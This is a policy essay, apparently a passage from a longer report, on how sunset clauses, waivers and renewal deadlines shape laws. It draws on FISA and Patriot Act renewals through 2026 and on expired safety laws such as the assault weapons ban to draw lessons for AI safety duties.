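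Others expect temporary laws to reduce spending on lobbying. George Yin, a law professor, argues that a short-lived law is worth less to the people who want it. Gersen's arithmetic supports this. If a company gains 1 million dollars a year from a law and values each year's benefit at 90 percent of the previous year's, a permanent law is worth 10 million dollars to it today. A five-year law with no prospect of renewal is worth about 4.1 million. The company should pay less for the shorter law, though it may have to pay again in five years. Kysar replies that limits on campaign contributions make several small payments more useful to a legislator than one large one.

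In *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, Fagan and Faure (2011) accept Kysar's argument about tax law but object that it does not apply to every kind of regulation. This matters for AI because a tax break has a few wealthy beneficiaries who will pay to renew it, while a safety duty benefits a large public whose members each have little to gain. The companies that pay to comply with the duty have more reason to lobby at the deadline, and they would lobby to let it lapse or to weaken it. Kysar also treats emergency and experimental laws as a partial exception to the general preference for lasting laws, and many AI rules could claim to be experimental.

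Expiry dates also put pressure on lawmakers' time, because they set when Congress has to act even if it lacks the time to act carefully. A 1992 study by Christine DeGregorio, which Gersen and Kysar both cite, found that expiring statutes significantly constrained the agendas of 56 percent of congressional committee chairs. Kysar imagines a Congress that plans to renew a tax law in the fall but has to write complex security legislation in the same months after a terrorist attack. The tax law might then lapse or get a rushed vote.

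When a legislature's calendar is crowded, the easy choice is to extend every temporary law for another year. Eyal-Cohen (2020), in *Unintended Legislative Inertia*, calls temporary legislation a double-edged sword for this reason. Some temporary laws do end, but many are extended repeatedly and develop the inertia that their expiry dates were supposed to prevent.

### Who gains if nobody votes

A single committee or house of Congress can block a renewal, so those who gain from a law's expiry can get their way without passing anything. Kysar cites the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued that sunsets simply give the advantage of inertia to opponents of regulation.

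An expiry date changes what each side can demand, even if nobody lets the law lapse. Suppose a full testing duty is worth 100 to the public, a weak version is worth 40, and no duty is worth 0. A committee chair who sides with the industry offers to support the weak version. Supporters of the full duty can refuse and keep the 100 if the duty is permanent, but if it is about to expire, refusing leaves them with nothing, so they may accept 40 even though the chair has not persuaded anyone that the weak version is better.

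When the law gives the executive a power it wants to keep, expiry puts the pressure on the executive. An intelligence agency that is about to lose access to communications has to ask Congress for a renewal, and members can demand more reports, stricter limits or a role for judges in return. Gersen similarly argues that agencies in general may use their power in ways the legislature did not intend, and that a sunset brings them back to ask for more time.

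Congress has this leverage only if enough members are willing to let the power expire. The executive can warn that people would die if it lapsed, and a legislator who votes no may get the blame for the next attack. If the agency knows that members will always give in, it has no reason to concede anything. Few legislators face such a risk when an AI testing duty expires, because the harm may appear years later and be hard to trace to the missing test, while companies would notice the savings at once.

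The same logic suggests that a sunset is safer if something companies want to keep expires with the safety rule. The Great American AI Act draft would end its ban on some state laws at the same time as the powers of the federal AI safety office. Companies would want to keep the ban, so they would have a reason to help save the office if its supporters in Congress refused to renew one without the other. But no Congress can bind a later one to such a deal.

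### Adding up the gains and losses

A simple formula shows when a sunset is worth having. Suppose a legislature can pass a testing duty permanently or with a five-year sunset, and nobody yet knows whether the duty will turn out to be good or bad. Let *q* be the chance that it is bad, *c* the harm from keeping a bad rule after the fifth year, and *b* the value of keeping a good one. With a sunset, a bad rule lapses with probability *sB* and a good rule with probability *sG*. If the duty were permanent, lawmakers would repeal it with probability *rB* if it was bad and *rG* if it was good. The expected gain from adding the sunset is then:

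*q·c·(sB − rB) − (1 − q)·b·(sG − rG)*

A sunset clause can end rules that would otherwise have stayed, which is a benefit if the rules are bad and a loss if they are good.

In an invented example, a rule has a 30 percent chance of being bad, and *b* and *c* are both 100. A bad rule has a 60 percent chance of lapsing under the sunset but only a 10 percent chance of repeal if permanent, so the expected benefit of the sunset is 0.3 × 100 × 0.5, or 15. A good rule has a 5 percent chance of repeal if permanent. If it has a 30 percent chance of lapsing under the sunset, the expected loss is 0.7 × 100 × 0.25, or 17.5, and the sunset produces a net loss of 2.5. If its chance of lapsing is only 15 percent, the expected loss falls to 7 and the sunset produces a net gain of 8.

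The result therefore depends heavily on how often good rules lapse by accident or because someone blocks a vote. With a 30 percent chance of losing a good rule, the sunset does more good than harm only if more than a third of such rules are bad. With a 15 percent chance, it does more good than harm if more than a sixth are bad. Lawmakers must also be able to tell good rules from bad ones. If both kinds had a 30 percent chance of lapsing, the sunset would result in a loss of 11.5.

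The result also depends on how much a good rule is worth. If it is worth 300 because it might prevent a disaster, the sunset produces an expected loss of 6 even when good rules lapse only 15 percent of the time. A power that the executive fights to keep may be unlikely to expire, whether it is good or bad. If a sunset raises the chance of ending a bad power only from 10 to 15 percent, and leaves the chance of losing a good one at 5 percent, the expected gain is just 1.5.

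The sum so far omits the cost of renewal and the changes lawmakers make when they renew. Suppose the hearings, lobbying and negotiations cost 3. Suppose also that a renewed rule is worth 10 more than it would have been without the sunset if lawmakers update it, or 10 less if its supporters have to make concessions. In the example, the legislature renews the rule 71.5 percent of the time when good rules have a 15 percent chance of lapsing, and 61 percent when that chance is 30 percent.

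| What the sum includes | Good rules lapse 15% of the time | Good rules lapse 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse and repeal only | +8 | −2.5 |
| Also the cost of renewing | +5 | −5.5 |
| Also amendments that improve the rule | +12.15 | +0.6 |
| Instead, amendments that weaken the rule | −2.15 | −11.6 |

In both columns, whether the sunset does more good than harm depends on the amendments. Counting expired laws is therefore not enough to judge a sunset. It can be worthwhile even if it often ends good rules, as long as renewal improves the ones that survive. It can also do harm while rarely ending good rules, if each renewal weakens them.

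### Waivers when the legislature is slow

Waivers address outdated provisions without putting the whole rule at risk. Barron and Rakoff's *In Defense of Big Waiver* starts from the difficulty Congress has in updating its statutes, and argues that Congress can pass a detailed law more readily if an agency may later set parts of it aside. The law stays workable as conditions change, and its text gives the public a standard for judging the agency's changes, which a vague law that left the content to the agency would not provide.

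This argument has some force for AI. A statute might require a particular test that researchers later find useless. An agency with a waiver power could accept a better test within months, while Congress might take years to amend the law. The original requirement would also apply to everyone until the agency decided, so it would not lapse just because Congress ran out of time to renew it.

One objection to waivers is that officials end up rewriting the law case by case. Suppose Congress requires every large AI developer to hire an outside auditor. The agency excuses one company because it has a strong internal safety team. A competitor with a similar team asks for the same treatment, and the agency finds it hard to refuse. After a dozen such decisions, large developers can in practice audit themselves, which Congress never voted to allow. The agency could also attach conditions to each waiver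 and so impose duties that Congress never passed.

Barron and Rakoff's argument holds up better when an agency waives a requirement openly for everyone in the same position than when it makes private bargains. Published reasons and court review would help, but they would not fully restore Congress's control. If a president's officials waive a duty and Congress passes a bill to restore it, the president can veto the bill, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override. A broad waiver power can therefore have much the same effect as a sunset, because the duty lapses unless Congress acts, but the agency chooses the date.

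The effect of waivers depends largely on the agency's aims. An agency that believes in the duty and understands the technology can use waivers to remove the parts that do not work, but one whose leaders dislike the duty can use the same power to end it without a vote in Congress.

### Limits that move with the regulator's beliefs

Even a well-meaning agency may struggle to judge waiver requests, because the company asking usually knows more about the technology than the agency does. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) use a mathematical model to determine what a regulator should do when it does not know what a developer will learn, or how fast.

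In the model, a new technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of the odds. The developer then decides how far to take the technology and privately learns more about it along the way. The regulator can tax each level of development or make it too costly to go further, but it cannot make the tax depend on whether the technology later proves harmful. It looks for the policy that does best if the developer's learning goes in the worst possible way for the regulator.

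Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a simple policy achieves this. The developer pays a fixed fee to take part and can then develop the technology freely up to a hard limit. The regulator sets that limit to maximize the expected combined benefit to itself and the developer, given what both believed at the start.

The freedom below the limit is useful because the developer is always more willing to continue than the regulator. If private test results worry the developer enough to stop, the regulator would have wanted to stop too, and an extra tax on each step could only distort that decision. The fixed limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", where the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator would stop if it had the same information.

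A simplified version of one of their examples shows how large the gap can become. Each step of development gives both the developer and society a benefit of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 1 if it is harmful. If it is harmful, society also loses the square of the total number of steps. A developer who is 51 percent sure that the technology is beneficial expects to gain 0.02 per step, and so keeps going. After ten steps, the developer's expected gain is 0.2, while society's expected loss is 48.8 and will keep growing unless development is limited.

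For many policies without a hard limit, the worst case is a technology whose harms are rare and sudden. Each month without an accident makes the developer slightly more confident, so it continues until an accident happens. A long record without a disaster is evidence of safety, but the regulator may need a much longer record than the developer does before going further.

The basic proof assumes that the regulator learns nothing after setting the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo then let the regulator learn, and prove that the limit should change with the regulator's own beliefs. The regulator can loosen the limit as it grows more confident and tighten it as it grows more worried. The limit should not change merely because the developer has become more optimistic, since the regulator cannot reliably tell whether that optimism is justified.

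An agency that checks the evidence itself before granting a waiver would be following the spirit of this result. The SANDBOX Act's presumption that an agency has no objection if it misses a deadline would conflict with it, because a limit would change even though the agency had learned nothing. If a company can rewrite its own safety framework, the limits depend on the company's beliefs. A sunset clause removes the limit on a date that lawmakers chose years earlier, whatever the regulator thinks by then.

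The proof rests on assumptions that often do not hold in real regulation. The model has only one developer, so no competitor can overtake a company that stops at the limit. It assumes the regulator can enforce its limits and does not give in to lobbying. It also assumes the developer always wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, though a cautious company facing a government eager for growth might want to stop sooner. Because the policy guards against the worst case, it also gives up some benefits whenever the developer's confidence is justified.

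Koh and Sanguanmoo also treat development as irreversible, because people who have learned how to build something dangerous will still know how later. This assumption fits the knowledge of how to make a weapon, or a model whose files anyone can download. It fits hiring software less well, because an employer can stop using it, although the applicants it wrongly rejected may already have lost their chance at the job.

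## The record of surveillance laws with expiry dates

Surveillance powers provide the longest test of these arguments. Since 2001 Congress has set expiry dates for some of the US government's strongest powers to collect messages and records, and it has considered nine times whether to keep them. People gain privacy when one of these powers expires, whereas the expiry of a safety duty leaves them with less protection.

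All of the powers are part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which governs spying from inside the United States on foreign powers and their agents. Under the original act, the government must show a special court probable cause to believe that each target is a foreign power or works for one. The court usually hears only the government's side, and its orders are classified, so members of Congress voting on a renewal depend heavily on what the agencies choose to tell them.

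### The Patriot Act, 2001 to 2020

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act shortly after the September 11 attacks and set some of its new powers to expire on December 31, 2005. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) describes three powers that stayed temporary. "Roving" wiretaps let agents keep listening to a target who changed phones. Section 215 let the government demand "any tangible thing" relevant to an investigation. The old law had covered only the records of transport carriers, hotels, storage firms and car rental companies. The "lone wolf" provision, which Congress added in 2004, allowed surveillance of a foreigner suspected of terrorism even if there was no evidence linking that person to a group.

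The first deadline produced a real debate. JURIST's *PATRIOT Games* (2006) reports that a House motion to reconsider some of the sunsets failed by 209 votes to 218, so it would have passed if five members had switched sides. But members had poor information. FindLaw's *The Important but Flawed USA Patriot Act* notes that the agencies had supplied anecdotes about how they used the law, but the Justice Department had not answered requests for a comprehensive report on the expiring provisions.

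After a short extension, Congress passed a law in 2006 that made most of the temporary provisions permanent. It kept expiry dates for the three that Liu describes and tightened one of those three, Section 215. Originally, agents only had to tell the court they wanted the records for an investigation. The 2006 law required them to state facts showing reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant, and required one of three senior FBI officials to approve requests for library, medical or gun sale records. For the provisions that became permanent, however, the 2006 reauthorization was the only scheduled review, and Congress conducted it without the report it had asked for.

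At the next deadlines, Congress only postponed the expiry date and left the powers unchanged. A defense spending law moved the date from December 2009 to February 2010, and later extensions moved it to February 2011, May 2011 and June 2015. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* counts seven renewals of Section 215 before 2015.

The public did not know during these renewals that the National Security Agency was using Section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. News organizations revealed the program in the summer of 2013, using documents that a contractor, Edward Snowden, had leaked. The three powers expired on June 1, 2015. The next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restricted the government's collection of records and renewed the powers until December 2019.

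Just Security argues that the reform needed both the leak and the deadline. The order of events supports this. Seven renewals before the leak left the bulk program unchanged, and nearly two years of public anger after it produced no statute until the powers were about to expire. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* similarly suggests that without a deadline the program might have survived intact. The deadline mattered because supporters needed a new law to keep the program and could not simply block a reform bill, which is the bargaining effect described in the previous section.

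One episode cannot show how much the leak and the deadline each contributed, and Congress might eventually have acted on the leak alone. But the deadline is the only one of the two that a legislature can write into a law. Because lawmakers cannot count on a leak to show them how officials use a power before they renew it, they have to require disclosure in the statute and enforce the requirement.

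In December 2019 Congress extended the three powers by three months, to March 15, 2020, and this last deadline passed almost unnoticed. The Senate had passed a further 77-day extension by March 16, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken* (2020). The New York Times reported that House members returned briefly to Washington to vote on an economic stimulus package, but their leaders did not bring up the surveillance bill, and a spokeswoman for Speaker Nancy Pelosi did not explain why. *Government FISA Authorities Sunset With No Clear Path For Reauthorization* (2020) describes the expiry as lost amid the coronavirus legislation.

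A year later Congress still had not renewed the powers, which the government had called critical for years. A saving clause let agents keep using them in investigations that had begun before the deadline and for offenses that might have taken place before it, so the powers ended gradually. Civil liberties groups got the outcome they had failed to win in earlier debates, but not because Congress had weighed the evidence and agreed with them.

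### Section 702 from 2008 to 2024

Section 702 of FISA also grew out of a temporary law. After September 11, the Bush administration collected communications outside the FISA system, arguing that FISA's procedures were too burdensome. The program became public in 2005, and the administration then took it to the FISA court. When the court decided in May 2007 that it had to approve each target itself, the administration complained of an "intelligence gap". Congress responded in August with the Protect America Act, which was to last 180 days. It expired in February 2008, and Congress replaced it in July with a law that included Section 702. This history comes from the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025).

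Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out how intelligence agencies will choose targets, protect Americans' information and search what they collect. If the FISA court approves it, the agencies can for up to a year order American phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each person. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025.

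The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with those targets. Most of the argument over Section 702 is about whether the FBI should be able to search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant. Critics regard this as a way around the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches. Officials reply that the government obtained the messages lawfully, and that agents usually run such searches early in an investigation, before they could show a judge probable cause.

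Congress has put a new expiry date in every renewal. In 2012 it changed only the date. The January 2018 renewal required the attorney general to adopt search procedures consistent with the Constitution and limited the FBI's searches. It also generally barred "abouts" collection, the gathering of messages that mention a target but are not to or from one. The agencies could restart this collection with the FISA court's authorization and notice to Congress, normally 30 days ahead.

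In 2023 Congress again ran short of time to renew Section 702. It used the annual defense bill to move the expiry date to April 19, 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 Sunset, Authorization, and Potential Extension* (2024). On April 20, the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act renewed Section 702 for two years.

The 2024 act banned abouts collection outright. It required FBI agents to get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer before searching for an American, except in an emergency, and to write down the facts that justified the search. Searches for politicians and journalists needed approval from the FBI's deputy director. The act also prohibited most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

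But the same act widened the program. The government could now use Section 702 to gather intelligence on the international drug trade and to vet every foreigner applying to travel to the United States. It could also demand help from almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, apart from places such as homes, hotels and restaurants. In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) described these providers as "a dizzying range" of companies and organizations. House Intelligence Committee Democrats, in their *Ranking Member Himes One Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702*, instead credit the act with more than 50 reforms that strengthened protections for Americans. The number of reforms is a poor guide to whether the act strengthened protections overall, because one broad new definition can outweigh many small safeguards.

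FBI searches for Americans fell sharply. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a roundup by the privacy site anoni.net, gives the FBI's figures as 119,383 searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The government reported that the 2025 figure had "slightly increased", though it was about a third higher than in 2024. The expiry date contributed to the overall fall, but it is hard to say how much. The 2024 act wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already had, and the bureau may have adopted them partly because it needed Congress to renew the program. Goitein warns that the FBI does not track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

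A federal district court was the first to adopt the reform that critics wanted most, holding in February 2025 that the government generally needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for information about an American. The court still let prosecutors use the evidence in that case because the agents had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

### The lapse of June 2026

The 2024 act set the next deadline for April 20, 2026. President Trump wanted Congress to renew the program without changes, while members of both parties wanted a warrant requirement. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that the House passed a longer renewal by 235 votes to 191. The bill had little chance in the Senate, and a day later both chambers passed a 45-day extension to keep negotiating. In *Victory! 702 has Expired!*, McKinney (2026) complained on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a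 digital rights group, that Congress had been putting off the decision for months.

Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no known background in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. According to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), Democrats refused to support an extension of Section 702 until Trump withdrew the choice, because Pulte had used his housing post to pursue mortgage fraud investigations of people Trump saw as adversaries. A last House vote failed, and Section 702 expired on June 12, its first lapse since Congress created it.

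The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, disputes that Pulte was the main cause. It points out that Speaker Mike Johnson had failed twice to advance a renewal before the appointment, and that seven Republicans joined Democrats to block the Senate's bill. Both explanations are probably partly true. Doubts about warrantless searches made the majority for renewal fragile, and the appointment gave Democrats who normally voted for it a reason to vote no.

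The president soon offered Democrats a more acceptable nominee, but then demanded that Congress also pass the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter identification and proof of citizenship. Common Dreams called this the second time Trump had derailed the renewal. Neither the appointment nor the voting bill concerned how well Section 702 worked. When a law must be renewed by a certain date, anyone whose support matters can ask for something unrelated in return.

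### Why the surveillance continued

The agencies kept collecting messages after June 12 because the FISA court had approved a new one-year certification in March, and the 2008 law has a saving clause under which any order or directive "shall continue in effect" until its own expiry date. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

The companies must still cooperate. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the FISA court can still enforce the directives and hold a company in contempt for refusing. The clause also preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits by their customers. After the Protect America Act expired in 2008, the court ruled that similar wording let it enforce directives that officials had issued earlier. Some lawmakers still feared that a company might go to court and stop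 handing over data in the meantime. McDaniel (2026) found in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to fail eventually.

If Congress does nothing before the certification ends, the agencies will generally have to go back to seeking a separate court order for each target. That would be a large change for a program with about 350,000 targets. The government says Section 702 contributes to more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing.

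Six days before Section 702 lapsed, the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorizing surveillance to fill the gap. The Bush administration had claimed a similar power after 2001. If a president did so again and the courts allowed it, the expiry of Section 702 would remove the limits Congress had written but leave much of the surveillance in place.

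The saving clause prevented a quarrel over an appointment from causing a sudden loss of intelligence. It also removed most of the deadline's pressure on Congress, since members could let the statute expire in June and leave for recess without ending the program.

### The dispute over renewal in the defense bill

In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Supporters of Section 702 wanted to renew it before then. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told Politico that the plan was to attach the renewal to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

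The top Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, also wanted a renewal by the end of the year, according to Sledge (2026) in The Intercept, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Himes was in line to chair the House committee in January but warned that waiting would produce "a very different 702". Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long pressed for a warrant requirement, opposed any renewal in 2026 without major reforms and said that real reform had never felt so close.

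The director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the director of the CIA wrote to Congress that delaying the renewal of Section 702 would endanger the lives of Americans at home and troops abroad. On November 12, the advocacy group Demand Progress and 26 other organizations asked congressional leaders to keep the renewal out of the defense bill. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) argues that the new Congress would give privacy supporters more leverage. As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether to include the renewal in the bill.

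A large defense bill is a poor place to review a surveillance program, because members who object to one section can vote against it only by opposing the whole bill. The two sides were therefore arguing about which Congress should decide, as well as what it should decide. Politicians have long paid attention to expiry dates. The Sedition Act of 1798, which made it a crime to publish certain criticisms of the government, expired on the last day of John Adams's presidency, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*. His opponents therefore took office without the power his administration had used against its critics.

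### Nine rounds of renewal

The table groups each short extension with the decision that followed it. Many extensions lasted only weeks or months, so counting each one separately would exaggerate how often Congress made a decision. The table leaves out the Protect America Act, which Congress always meant to replace.

| Round | Powers | Result | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | Patriot Act | Amended | Most temporary powers became permanent; stricter rules for Section 215 |
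| 2009–10 | Patriot Act | Clean extension | None |
| 2011 | Patriot Act | Clean extension | None |
| 2012 | Section 702 | Clean extension | None |
| 2015 | Patriot Act | Amended after a one-day lapse | New limits on collecting records |
| 2017–18 | Section 702 | Amended | Limits on FBI searches; abouts collection restricted |
| 2019–20 | Patriot Act | Lapsed | Three powers ended for new investigations |
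| 2023–24 | Section 702 | Amended | More checks on FBI searches; more companies and purposes covered |
| 2026 | Section 702 | Lapsed | Existing certification continues until March 2027 |

Congress amended the surveillance law in four rounds, changed only the expiry date in three, and let the powers lapse in two. The 2015 and 2018 laws mostly restricted the government, while the 2006 and 2024 laws added safeguards but also made powers permanent or broader.

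Three of the four rounds before the Snowden leak ended in clean extensions, but none of the five after it did. This fits the view that deadlines do more when the public knows what it is being asked to renew. But many Republicans also came to distrust the intelligence agencies after the investigation of Trump's 2016 campaign, and the attacks of 2001 grew more distant. Nine rounds, all on related powers in one country, are too few to separate these causes.

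### The paradox of counterterrorism sunsets

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates entrench the harsh laws they are supposed to correct. A sunset makes such a law easier to pass, because worried legislators can tell themselves that it is only temporary. Supporters of sunsets expect Congress to reconsider the law calmly once the crisis has passed, but Berman argues that they misjudge how circumstances will have changed by the expiry date and overlook how strongly the president shapes counterterrorism policy. If Congress then fails to correct the law, the sunset has helped to create a lasting law that legislators might otherwise have resisted. Berman concludes that people who care about civil liberties should stop treating sunsets as an effective safeguard.

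The Patriot Act's history up to 2013 fits this account well. Congress accepted many new powers on a temporary basis, made most of them permanent at the first deadline, and then routinely extended the rest. The later history fits less well, because Congress has twice let powers lapse and has passed significant restrictions.

The claim that sunsets help bad laws pass is the hardest part to test, because it depends on whether legislators would have voted no without one. In a close vote, a sunset might win over the last few members needed to pass a law that would otherwise have failed. If a frightened legislature would have passed the law by a wide margin anyway, the sunset does no harm to civil liberties and offers at least a chance of revision. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) reports that critics in Australia call sunset clauses the "spoonful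 of sugar" that helps parliament swallow bad legislation.

Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, takes the opposite view from Berman and looks at two laws that had no expiry date. In 2001 Congress authorized the president to use military force against those behind the September 11 attacks, and in 2002 it authorized force against Iraq. Lauenroth argues that sunsets would "almost certainly" have produced a narrower and more accurate counterterrorism authorization over time, because presidents would have had to return to Congress for support.

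The comparison is useful because a disappointing sunset clause may still be better than a permanent law that nobody revisits. But "almost certainly" is too strong, because Congress extended the Patriot Act powers in 2010 and 2011 without changing them and might have done the same with an authorization for war.

Another defense of sunsets is that their main purpose was accountability, not ending laws. Blackbourn (2016), in *Do sunset clauses work?*, finds that expiry dates in British and Australian terrorism laws have rarely ended the measures. Blackbourn argues from the parliamentary debates that legislators wanted to make sure parliament would look again at exceptional powers it had often passed in haste.

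Sunset clauses do not always achieve even this. Britain's power to restrict terrorism suspects without convicting them was due to expire on December 13, 2016, five years after Parliament created it. The House of Commons approved its continuation without debate. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* (2018) points out that MPs have other ways to examine such powers, including committee inquiries and questions to ministers. An undebated continuation order adds little to that scrutiny. It also gives opponents less chance to demand changes than the bill Congress has to pass.

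### What carries over to safety duties

The survival rate of surveillance powers is a poor guide to how AI safety duties would fare, because surveillance powers have permanent and influential supporters inside the government. When Section 702 expired, three of the country's most senior officials asked Congress to restore it and warned that people could die without it. If an AI testing duty lapsed, the companies it had bound would have little reason to ask for it back.

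Berman's paradox therefore works differently for laws that impose duties. A sunset may help a safety law pass by reassuring its opponents, as it did with New York's limit on replacing state workers. But the law may then expire, and its supporters will have accepted temporary protection when they might have won a permanent one. The compromise was still worth making if the permanent version had no chance of passing.

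The 2024 renewal of Section 702 required every FBI search for an American to be audited within 180 days. The requirement was due to end after two years, or as soon as the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing searches. The FBI could therefore help end the requirement early by setting up such a process. An AI law could have the same weakness if it made outside audits temporary and let them stop once a company had set up an internal safety team.

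The surveillance laws' lessons about information apply more directly to AI safety duties. Congress repeatedly renewed Section 215 without a public account of its main use, and in 2006 it made most of the other temporary powers permanent without the report it had requested. Lawmakers deciding whether to keep an AI testing duty could face the same problem if only the developers know the test results. Requiring companies to publish test results and incident reports before the duty expires would help, especially if a regulator could penalize those that didn't.

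Accidents of timing also matter for duties, and probably more than they do for powers. The Patriot Act powers lapsed while Congress was dealing with a pandemic, and the renewal of Section 702 became entangled with an appointment and a voting bill. In both cases a saving clause softened the result. An ordinary saving clause in an AI law might preserve penalties for past violations but would not require anyone to test a new model. A broader clause could keep the duty in force for every model whose training began before the deadline. That would give Congress some time to repair an accidental lapse, but any model whose training began later would be exempt.

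## What happened when safety and rights laws reached their expiry dates

Six American laws on safety and rights are more comparable to AI safety duties than surveillance powers are. The federal assault weapons ban, a security program for chemical plants, and a California ban on face recognition in police body cameras all lapsed. A law on sharing warnings about cyberattacks also lapsed, and Congress then revived it for a few months at a time. Congress renewed the Voting Rights Act's preclearance rule and the fees that pay for drug reviews. These cases show who wanted each law to continue and who was able to stop it, but they were picked for their contrasts, so they cannot show how often protections expire.

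### The assault weapons ban

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns for ten years. Semiautomatic guns reload themselves after each shot but fire only once per trigger pull. The law named some models and generally covered others with two or more military-style features, such as a folding stock or a barrel threaded for a silencer. It also banned most magazines that hold more than ten rounds. People could keep or sell the guns and magazines they already owned.

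Opponents first tried to repeal the assault weapons ban. The House passed a repeal bill in the next Congress, but President Clinton promised to veto it and the Senate's leader did not make it a priority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiautomatic Assault Weapons Ban*. By 2004 opponents no longer needed a repeal, because the ban would expire that year unless Congress extended it. In March most voting senators supported adding a ten-year extension to another bill, but that bill failed, and the ban expired on September 13.

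Lawmakers had an evaluation, but it came out only about a month before the ban was due to expire. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper, Woods and Roth, 2004), funded by the Justice Department, reported mixed results. The share of gun crimes involving the banned guns fell by between 17 and 72 percent in the six cities studied. But most studies had found that these guns were involved in only about 2 percent of gun crimes before the ban. Guns with large magazines accounted for 14 to 26 percent, and criminals' use of large magazines in other guns held steady or rose until at least the late 1990s.

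The exemption for existing equipment probably explains much of this. The gun industry estimated that the country had 25 million large magazines in 1995, and dealers imported another 4.7 million older ones by 2000. Manufacturers could also make a banned gun legal by removing features that had little to do with how it fired. Koper and colleagues concluded that they could not clearly credit the ban with any of the recent fall in gun violence, and that the effects of renewing it would be "small at best". They also warned that it was too early for a final judgment, because the old magazines would take years to disappear.

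Ten years was therefore too short to test this ban fairly. An AI law that exempts models already on the market could have the same problem, although people replace software much faster than guns.

Researchers still disagree about what the ban achieved. In *Public Mass Shootings* (2024), Lundberg, Fox and colleagues counted 184 attacks between 1966 and 2022 in which someone shot and killed at least four people in public within 24 hours. After adjusting for the national homicide rate, they found that the five-year average of annual attacks rose by 0.10 a year before the ban, fell by 0.06 a year while it was in force, and rose by 0.20 a year afterward. They estimate that the ban prevented about five attacks and that keeping it would have prevented up to 38 more by 2022.

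These estimates depend on the trends. The raw counts average 1.9 attacks a year before the ban, 3.4 during it and 5.3 after it, so attacks were more common during the ban than before. The figure of 38 also assumes that ten years of decline would have continued for another 18 years. Neighboring points in a five-year average share four years of data, and the study's standard errors do not correct for this, so the results probably look more certain than they are. Lundberg and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for gun sales or the growth of online media, which may inspire attackers.

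The two studies also measure different things. Public mass shootings make up less than 1 percent of gun homicides in the United States, so a ban could prevent some of them without visibly changing the total. Broader reviews of the research show a similar pattern. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) found limited evidence that bans on large magazines may reduce mass shootings. In January, RAND (2026) announced the final planned edition of its review, which covers 207 studies. NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, quotes RAND's research as describing the evidence on total homicides as "inconclusive" for both kinds of ban.

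More than twenty years after the ban ended, the evidence still has not settled whether it worked. Lawmakers who required conclusive proof before renewing it would probably have let it lapse even if they had read every study. No federal ban has replaced it, though some states have their own. *New Report*, from the gun control advocacy group Everytown, mentions new laws in Rhode Island and Virginia.

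### California's ban on face recognition in body cameras

In January 2020, California began a three-year ban on police use of face recognition and other biometric surveillance on body cameras or their footage. A bill to make the ban permanent failed in the state Senate in 2022, and the ban ended on January 1, 2023. No statewide ban replaced it at that point, although local rules such as San Francisco's still applied.

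The legislature had not ordered an evaluation, and a good one would have been difficult. Police were not using the technology, so there was no local record of how often it would have caught a suspect or picked out the wrong person. One option would have been to study police forces elsewhere.

Police departments and the companies that wanted to sell them the technology gained from the default. Everyone who might walk past an officer's camera lost protection, and that group is too large and scattered to lobby as effectively as a police union.

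### A chemical security program that industry wanted to keep

Chemical companies, by contrast, asked Congress to keep regulating them. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS, to keep terrorists from stealing dangerous chemicals or turning a plant into a weapon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes how CFATS worked in *Chemical Security* (2026). Officials classed about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each of these had to write a security plan that met 18 standards. Inspectors visited every two years and could order the owner to fix problems.

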